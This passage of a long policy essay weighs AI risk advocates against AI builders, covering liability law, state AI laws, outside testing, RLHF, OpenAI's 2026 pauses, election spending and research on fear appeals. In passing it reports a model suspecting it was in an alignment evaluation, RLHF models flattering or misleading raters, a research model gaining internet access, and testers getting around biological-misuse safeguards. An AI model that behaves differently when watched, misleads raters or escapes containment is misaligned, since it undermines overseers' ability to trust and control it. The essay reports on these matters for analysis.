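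Narayanan and Kapoor partly addressed the possibility that they are wrong about superintelligence in a November 2025 essay written with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others who expect much faster progress. Both camps agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything humans can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should be able to see what the leading companies are building. So Narayanan and Kapoor would notice a serious danger earlier than most sceptics and limit many kinds of damage. Their plan is weakest against extinction, Yudkowsky's greatest worry, because a society could not recover from it.

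### Enforcing the laws that exist

When the alarm reached Congress in September, Wimbish and Dayen complained in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect that "mass panic" is a terrible setting for making policy (*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, 2026). In the subtitle, they ask why anyone would panic when they could use existing laws. They see talk of a coordinated slowdown as a plan for a cartel. In the same week, Lina Khan, who once led the Federal Trade Commission, also called for enforcing existing laws against dangerous AI products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

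The law professor Zephyr Teachout makes this case most fully in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She notes that AI companies have asked for their own regulator, immunity from competition law, and a federal bar on state rules. She argues that all of these would free them from the law that applies to everyone else. Technology investors got used to such treatment under Section 230, a 1990s law that protected websites from many lawsuits over what their users posted.

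Teachout thinks ordinary liability already prevents disasters. Companies that expect to pay for the harm they cause have a reason to avoid causing it, and investors have a reason not to fund companies that might. Securities regulators can also stop a share sale if the company hides its risks. Lawsuits helped make cars safer and made drug companies reveal dangers that regulators had missed. She prefers many enforcers to one, because a company that captures a federal agency still has to face fifty state attorneys general and anyone it has injured. She would also strengthen these laws and add new safety rules.

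Courts are already hearing defamation and wrongful death lawsuits against AI companies, and one has ended in a settlement. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* mentions these cases and says that Section 230 is generally thought not to protect companies from claims about what their models write.

But liability works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The average harm to the public is $200 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own average loss is only $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $50 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the public would gain four times that amount. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Liability would not work at all for extinction, because no courts or parties to a lawsuit would remain.

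The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution in which courts could award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A company whose agents broke into another firm's systems might then pay for the catastrophe it had risked as well as for the damage it did. Courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which the two camps cannot agree on. The same difficulty arises when someone asks a judge to stop a project before it has hurt anyone.

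Teachout's claim about investors also looks doubtful. Anthropic's chief executive spent September warning that AI agents could soon take over the internet, and investors still bought the company's shares when it went public a few weeks later. She could reply that investors would fear liability more if legislators had not spent decades weakening it.

Others argue that existing laws reduce the need for new ones. The technology industry group NetChoice (2023) published a one-page guide matching possible AI harms with the agencies and laws that already cover them, such as employment regulators for biased hiring and copyright law for stolen work. Chisholm (2026) makes a free-market version of the argument for the Foundation for Economic Education in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. Existing laws can deal well with familiar wrongs, but they are much less help with an AI that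 acts against its developer's wishes, because most were written for people and companies that do wrong themselves.

A bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, would make the position clearer by classing AI systems as products, so that people could sue a developer who failed to take reasonable care. The libertarian magazine Reason opposes the bill, and its article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that it would set back American AI and the economy. Anyone who thinks liability makes new regulation unnecessary should want liability law to be effective.

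In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object to relying on old laws at all. Programmers speak of technical debt when quick fixes pile up until nobody can improve the software without rebuilding it. Ramzanali and Lenhart think Congress has built up a similar debt by stretching laws meant for other industries to cover technology companies. They want Congress to rebuild the rules and create an expert agency. Teachout would accept such an agency only if the older laws stayed in force beside it.

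### Preemption

The technology industry's main legislative goal has been federal preemption of state AI laws. Supporters argue that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, that the burden falls hardest on start-ups, and that the delay would help China. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Lawfare reports that supporters of such rollbacks say consumer protection law already covers the most worrying uses of AI. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration has also urged other governments to take a hands-off approach, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

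One national rule would often be better than fifty. Models cross state borders, and a small company may struggle to follow dozens of different laws on chatbots and hiring software. The argument is weaker for the laws on catastrophic risk, which don't cover small developers. A company can usually satisfy both California and New York by reporting incidents within New York's shorter deadline.

Much depends on what replaces the state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have replaced some of them with federal evaluations. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* describes Trump and Senator Ted Cruz as leading a drive to remove state AI laws with no federal law to replace them. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, told Congress that it rejected both federal preemption of state laws and broad immunity for developers, and that a country does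 not have to choose between regulation and competitiveness.

Preempting state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules would not address any danger from AI, though people who think the danger is imaginary can consistently support it. It is also the proposal most open to the charge of having no plan. If the danger turned out to be real, California could no longer demand the incident reports that might reveal it, and nobody could require companies to act until Congress passed a law.

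## What each side's efforts have brought about

Risk advocates spent about two years winning California the power to demand those incident reports, which it has had only since January 2026. Whether any report has prevented harm is a separate question. Laws, safety tests and scientific papers are outputs, whereas an outcome is a harm prevented or a life improved. When an output leads to an outcome, it usually does so through useful action, meaning a change in what companies, governments or researchers do that plausibly lowers a risk or delivers a benefit.

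Both camps prefer to count what they produce, because its effects are harder to see. Effects are especially hard for risk advocates to show, because their greatest possible success is preventing a disaster.

### Two laws after a veto

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 with the support of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in risky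 settings.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener put much of this into SB 53. The new bill had no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Risk advocates have won two laws, though the industry got some provisions removed.

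The laws have probably changed companies' behaviour only a little so far, since most leading developers had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety plans. The larger change is that SB 53 lets California punish a company for breaking its own plan, which was previously only a promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its plan required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the plan's wording ambiguous. RAISE does not take effect until January.

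### Outside testers

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, started the project that became METR in 2022. Early the next year, before GPT-4's release, her team tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own, and found that it could not. In November 2023 the British government launched what is now the AI Security Institute, the first government body of its kind. Six months earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

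The institute has produced some of the best evidence that safeguards are improving. Its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but it took them longer with newer models. In December 2025 the institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for the second. A patient expert would still succeed, but many amateurs would presumably give up. The developer made the improvements, so the result does not show how much outside testing contributed to them.

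In November 2026, METR showed that an outside group can challenge a company's account of its own AI progress. After seeing internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it was relying on what it expected from future models. METR's influence was limited because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

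Testing may also be getting less reliable. The British institute reported in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Its good behaviour in such tests is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

### Training from human feedback

One technique from safety research has reached nearly everyone who uses a chatbot. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, wanted to train AI on goals that are hard to write down. They showed people two short clips of an AI's behaviour and asked which was better. A second model, the reward model, learned to score the clips so that the scores predicted people's choices. If clips A and B score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

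1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of two examples of an AI's behaviour a person would prefer, and the AI then practised to earn high scores from that model. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that people who worry about AI build nothing.

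But reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did not solve alignment, because a model can learn to please its raters by flattering or misleading them. Critics, including Alex Amadori, also complain that the method sped up the AI race. Christiano has argued that companies could have fixed many of the same problems in other ways, so the research mattered less than its critics think. If he is right, the research also deserves less credit for the benefits.

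### OpenAI's pauses

No major laboratory paused when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, but OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

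In November OpenAI described the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for holes. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough.

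These actions are useful because a model without live internet access would find it much harder to attack a company like Hugging Face. They also show that a leading laboratory can stop for 11 days without waiting for its rivals or the government, as David Sacks had dared it to do. But OpenAI wrote the rules itself and can change them, and a short pause to repair containment is much less than the worldwide slowdown many risk advocates want.

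### What builders can point to

AlphaFold is the builders' best-known contribution to science. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding a single shape by experiment can take years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes with about the same accuracy as experiments. The company has since published free predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

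Medical trials come closer to measuring outcomes. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which AI helped read the scans. With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading. The final results, published in January 2026, also showed 12% fewer cancers appearing between screenings, although a difference that small could be due to chance. A smaller trial tested a drug that Insilico Medicine had developed with AI for a deadly lung disease. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by about 20 in those on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients, so the result is promising but far from conclusive.

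Few risk advocates want to stop specialised systems like AlphaFold 2, which took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train. That is below the level at which even MIRI's draft agreement would require permission. The benefits of specialised AI are therefore a poor argument against restricting frontier models, whose own benefits would have to justify their risks.

Frontier models have brought some benefits. In November 2026 AI helped mathematicians prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof has not yet improved anyone's health, but basic research often takes decades to produce practical benefits. Computer security has benefited sooner. In 2025 Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite that attackers were preparing to exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from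 general release and gave major software companies access so that they could find and fix flaws first. One flaw the model found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Accelerationists can attribute this benefit to the more capable model, and risk advocates can attribute it to the cautious release.

Most of the industry's political victories have come from stopping or softening rules, such as SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring companies to report their largest training runs. That December, he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Whether these victories count as useful action depends on how real the danger is.

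### The charge that risk advocates sped up AI

Some critics agree that risk advocates have had a large effect, but think it was the opposite of what they intended. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) calls their record of steering AI "abysmal" and likens them to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to coal plants. The philosopher Émile P. Torres made a similar case in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), and thinks the race to build human-level AI might not exist without the risk advocates.

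Their evidence covers three of the leading laboratories:

- DeepMind: Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on advanced AI, with the investor Peter Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010, when they needed money for a company. Hassabis then asked Thiel for support at his house, and Thiel put in $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, invested the following year.
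- OpenAI: Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to it, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was also part of the motivation for founding it, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.
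- Anthropic: Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, worth $124 million. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was one of effective altruism's largest donors until his arrest for fraud, later invested $500 million.

The movement supplied people as well as money. Landau-Taylor says effective altruist leaders invited the laboratories to recruit at their conferences from 2015 until about 2022. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously. He was partly teasing, but the history supports his claim. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in a survey that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

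In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might inspire people to build AI faster. He says both already knew the argument and thought it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits of raising awareness would outweigh that risk.

He expects the same mistake to happen again in Washington. He argues that a government that believes AI is the key to the future will fund it for military purposes instead of restraining it. That hasn't quite happened so far. When the alarm reached the White House in September, Trump called it a hoax. In November 2025 he had launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. But the mission's stated aims were discovery and American technological leadership, which many people wanted long before they had heard of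 AI risk.

### Would others have built it anyway?

The founders' usual defence is that somebody would have built advanced AI anyway, so it was better for careful people to do it. Torres describes this as one reason so many risk advocates joined the race.

History partly supports this defence. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, including Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and large companies soon competed to hire such researchers. Google employees invented the transformer in 2017, and Google had an impressive chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of this depended on Yudkowsky's conferences. But Google had kept its chatbot from the public, and ChatGPT's success made Google hurry. Without risk advocates, powerful AI would probably still have arrived, perhaps a few years later.

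Even if that is true, it doesn't justify founding one laboratory after another. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google, and Amodei started Anthropic because he distrusted OpenAI. Each founder could argue that the race would continue without him, but each new laboratory added a competitor.

The argument is also misleading when several people use it at once. Suppose three laboratories could each build a dangerous system on their own. Each can truthfully say that its withdrawal would change nothing, but if all three withdrew, nobody would build the system.

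A better defence is that the critics treat people who disagreed with each other as a single group. Yudkowsky has condemned the founding of OpenAI, and Landau-Taylor himself reports that leading risk advocates regret helping to launch the laboratories. He also argues that they cannot explain why more time would help when American institutions are getting worse. But most people who want more time want it for technical alignment research, which can build on earlier results even while governments decline.

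It is odd for accelerationists to criticize Yudkowsky for speeding up AI, since by their own reasoning he deserves credit for it. If AI would prevent all of the world's 60 million deaths a year, which is a generous assumption, anyone who brought it forward by two years saved 120 million lives. The criticism is damaging mainly in the eyes of people who already think the AI race is harmful.

Torres concludes that governments should stop listening to these movements, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. The comparison is a good reason not to put Amodei in charge of the rules for his own industry. But governments should still check whether the danger is real, and the people who helped create it may know where it lies.

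### Money in the 2026 elections

Both camps spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future had far more money. It raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker of federal filings. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million together. In April, the group claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders cannot check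 the larger figure because one affiliate does not have to disclose its donors.

The gap in spending was smaller, at least in the first half of the year. Citation Needed's *Networks* shows that by July Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million and Public First $20.8 million. But Leading the Future had $51.2 million left, while Public First's committees had nothing. Public First's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), its lead committee's filing, lists only $3.4 million in contributions from April to June. Much of the network's money comes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, to which Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February, according to WYSU (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. Outsiders cannot easily verify that. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, and it passed nearly $10 million to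 the super PAC that backed Alex Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Bores, the co-author of RAISE, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The two networks spent $21.3 million on him, more than two-fifths of their primary spending. In this race, the safety side outspent its opponents, with all pro-safety groups spending a total of $19 million against $8 million from Leading the Future, according to Fortune (2026).

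Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had co-sponsored RAISE and promised to pursue the same AI agenda. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a pro-regulation advocacy group, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in that explanation, and the millions that Public First spent on Bores must have helped too. Still, Leading the Future spent $8 million, and the winner holds nearly the same views on AI as Bores. A news article that Encode AI reposted cites a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy who thought the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale.

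The table shows some of the other races that the networks or their allies spent money on.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Illinois, 2nd District primary | Leading the Future: $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. (Democrat) | Jackson lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost the general election |
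| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Several of these results come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). By the morning after the election, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money, and the side backed by most of that money had lost nine. The count includes both AI camps, so it doesn't show how well either one did.

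The networks' overall win rates look much better, but a group can raise its win rate by giving money to candidates who are certain to win anyway. An article posted by Representative Lieu's office reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries by the summer, as had everyone Public First supported except Bores. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the main cryptocurrency network, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

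Chow reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that Democrats won control of Congress and that most of the Republicans whom either AI network had backed in the closest races lost. A national swing towards the Democrats would explain much of that. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Graham's opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Even Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

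Risk advocates should be careful about claiming these results as support, because voters who oppose a nearby data centre may have no opinion about superintelligence. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Most of the advertisements linked the companies to the cost of living, data centres or corruption, though a few warned about AI's dangers.

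### Why credit is hard to assign

Many people belong on both sides. Hassabis led the work on AlphaFold and signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Amodei helped invent training from human feedback, founded Anthropic, which intensified the AI race, and now campaigns to slow that race down. Credit for Anthropic's security work could go to the people building AI, the people warning about it, or both.

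Incidents also change policy, often because somebody has already prepared a response. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating American drug companies in 1959, but his bill to regulate them was in trouble by the summer of 1962. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness and insomnia, had caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. The scandal created demand for a law, and Congress passed a stronger version of his bill within months.

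Suppose the law needed both the scandal and the senator to pass. Removing either one would have prevented it, so each gets full credit, and the shares add up to 200%. For the three laboratories that could each build a dangerous system alone, the shares added up to zero. The percentage of a result credited to risk advocates can therefore be meaningless. It is better to ask what would probably have happened if a particular group had done nothing.

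On that test, risk advocates have their strongest claim to credit for SB 53, because they campaigned for it and no AI disaster had forced legislators to act. Their claim to OpenAI's pauses is weaker. OpenAI ignored the 2023 call for a pause and stopped only after its own systems failed, although years of argument about pauses may have made stopping easier to consider. The same test applies to builders' claim to credit for AlphaFold. A university team in Seattle produced a nearly as accurate system in 2021, but the team had learned from DeepMind's presentation of AlphaFold's methods.

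The harms that warnings prevent are the hardest to count. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. Programmers replied that the repairs had worked. But some countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. Even this rough comparison is unavailable for AI, because every country with a frontier laboratory has heard the warnings.

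## How alarm and optimism affect people's willingness to act

A warning that prevents some harm may also cause harm. Jensen Huang told Ezra Klein in September that predictions of an AI catastrophe "are hurtful", according to Scribner. In May he had said that people who warn of an apocalypse are trying to help, but that their predictions will backfire. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of warnings that convince graduates not to become software engineers when the country needs more of them than ever.

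Other critics think fear paralyses people or distracts them from the damage AI already does, and still others think it scares away investors or pushes governments into bad laws. These are claims about cause and effect, so researchers can test them, although they have tested some much better than others.

### Does fear paralyse people?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them, such as the picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. According to the extended parallel process model, a widely used theory, a frightened person can respond in two ways, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes as controlling the danger and controlling the fear. A smoker, for example, can control the danger by quitting or control the fear by deciding that the picture is propaganda. The theory predicts that people will deal with the danger if they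 believe that a remedy works and that they can carry it out. Otherwise, they will tend to reject the message.

The idea that fear backfires goes back to 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school students lectures about tooth decay. The most frightening lecture changed their habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions Janis and Feshbach identified, which included ignoring the topic, becoming hostile to the speaker and playing down the threat. Risk advocates may recognise all of these in the backlash of September 2026. But people also attack a warning because they have thought about it and found it unconvincing, and the theory offers no way to distinguish them from people who are frightened.

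Later research mostly contradicts the 1953 result. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who saw the frightening message went along with its advice more than about 61% of the comparison group did. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

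Fear appeals worked better if they included an efficacy statement, which assures listeners that the recommended action works or that they can do it. The effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one. Messages without one still did not backfire, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably did. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones.

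Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants to find out which kind of assurance makes fear appeals more effective. Telling people that the remedy works helped, as when a message about tetanus described the vaccine as the best protection. Telling people they were capable of acting made no measurable difference.

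Some researchers still think fear appeals rarely work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a debate that has lasted for decades and has also divided health organisations. The critics' best evidence concerns behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín mention an earlier analysis of eight comparisons in which the effect on behaviour was only 0.11, small enough to be due to chance. Tannenbaum and colleagues found similar effects on behaviour and attitudes, but their studies were experiments, and real campaigns have to compete with other demands on people's attention.

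### From vaccines to AI policy

These results apply to AI only in part. Of the 248 samples, 202 concerned health, and more than half consisted of university students. Health messages usually promote a remedy that doctors have already tested and that people can use to protect themselves. People have no comparable way to protect themselves from a superintelligence. They can vote or write to a senator, but the benefit depends on what millions of other people and several governments do. The closest category Tannenbaum and colleagues examined was messages about the environment and society, which had an average effect of 0.24. With only 13 samples, however, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.02 and 0.45.

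The finding about remedies (e in the decision rule) is probably the most useful one for risk advocates. They cannot honestly promise that an AI law will work as well as a tetanus vaccine, but they can explain what it would do about a particular danger, such as an agent that escapes during testing. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a survey study on European AI rules, found that support for regulation depended largely on whether people thought the policy was adequate, which fits this advice. It also found that many respondents were both hopeful and fearful about AI.

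People's behavior is harder to change than their stated views. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening version of its message made no difference.

Climate change is a better comparison for AI risk than vaccination is because it also needs collective action. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts about the climate increased information sharing the most, while writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6%. No intervention got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several got them to do less.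 If AI is similar, alarming posts will spread widely but lead to much less work than their popularity suggests.

The few tests of messages about AI measure what people say. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people. According to the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, AI's risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to find out what works. However, the ranking does not show that messages about existential risk make people less willing to act.

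*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, suggests another reason for the poor result. A story that moves people to act needs somebody to rescue, and if everyone dies, the listener has nobody to rescue and no part to play. The post also cites surveys by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the post's authors work, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings of extinction became more common. People may have stopped paying attention to the warnings, or chatbots may have become familiar and seemed less threatening.

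A longer argument can change minds, at least among people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk among the audience at the Harvard event rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but this is very weak policy support because it commits them to nothing and names no policy.

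### Do warnings distract from present harms?

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" but that it is constructive to discuss and contain "actual risks". Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) made a harsher version of the charge, arguing that the hyped threat of an apocalypse misdirects both opposition to AI and efforts to regulate it.

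Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract individual readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

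Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If it also distracted them from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, their concern about those harms should have fallen. The table shows how that concern differed from the control group's.

| Belief about immediate harms | Effect when first measured | Effect in the third experiment |
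|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 effect suggests distraction, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people. None of the effects in the third experiment was statistically significant once they allowed for the number of tests. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

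The experiments are large, and they are strong evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. They cannot show what months of alarming news would do, and they don't cover the more serious version of the charge, which is about institutions, such as a Senate committee with limited days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that warnings could still affect research funding and regulators' attention, even if ordinary readers stay worried about bias.

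California is one encouraging case, though a single state cannot settle the question. In one session, its legislators passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and a law to protect users of companion chatbots, especially children. Governor Newsom signed the first in the autumn of 2025 and the second two weeks later.

### Public opinion before and after September 2026

Many Americans already believed AI threatened humanity before Jacob Coxon resigned, but few treated the threat as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. If people acted on their stated beliefs, those numbers would be much closer.

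In September, people's attention to AI seems to have changed more than their opinions of it. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had changed little since March.

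Support for regulation also grew, though part of the growth may have come before the alarm. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025. Before Coxon's posts, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) had already found that the share of Australians who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits had risen from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026.

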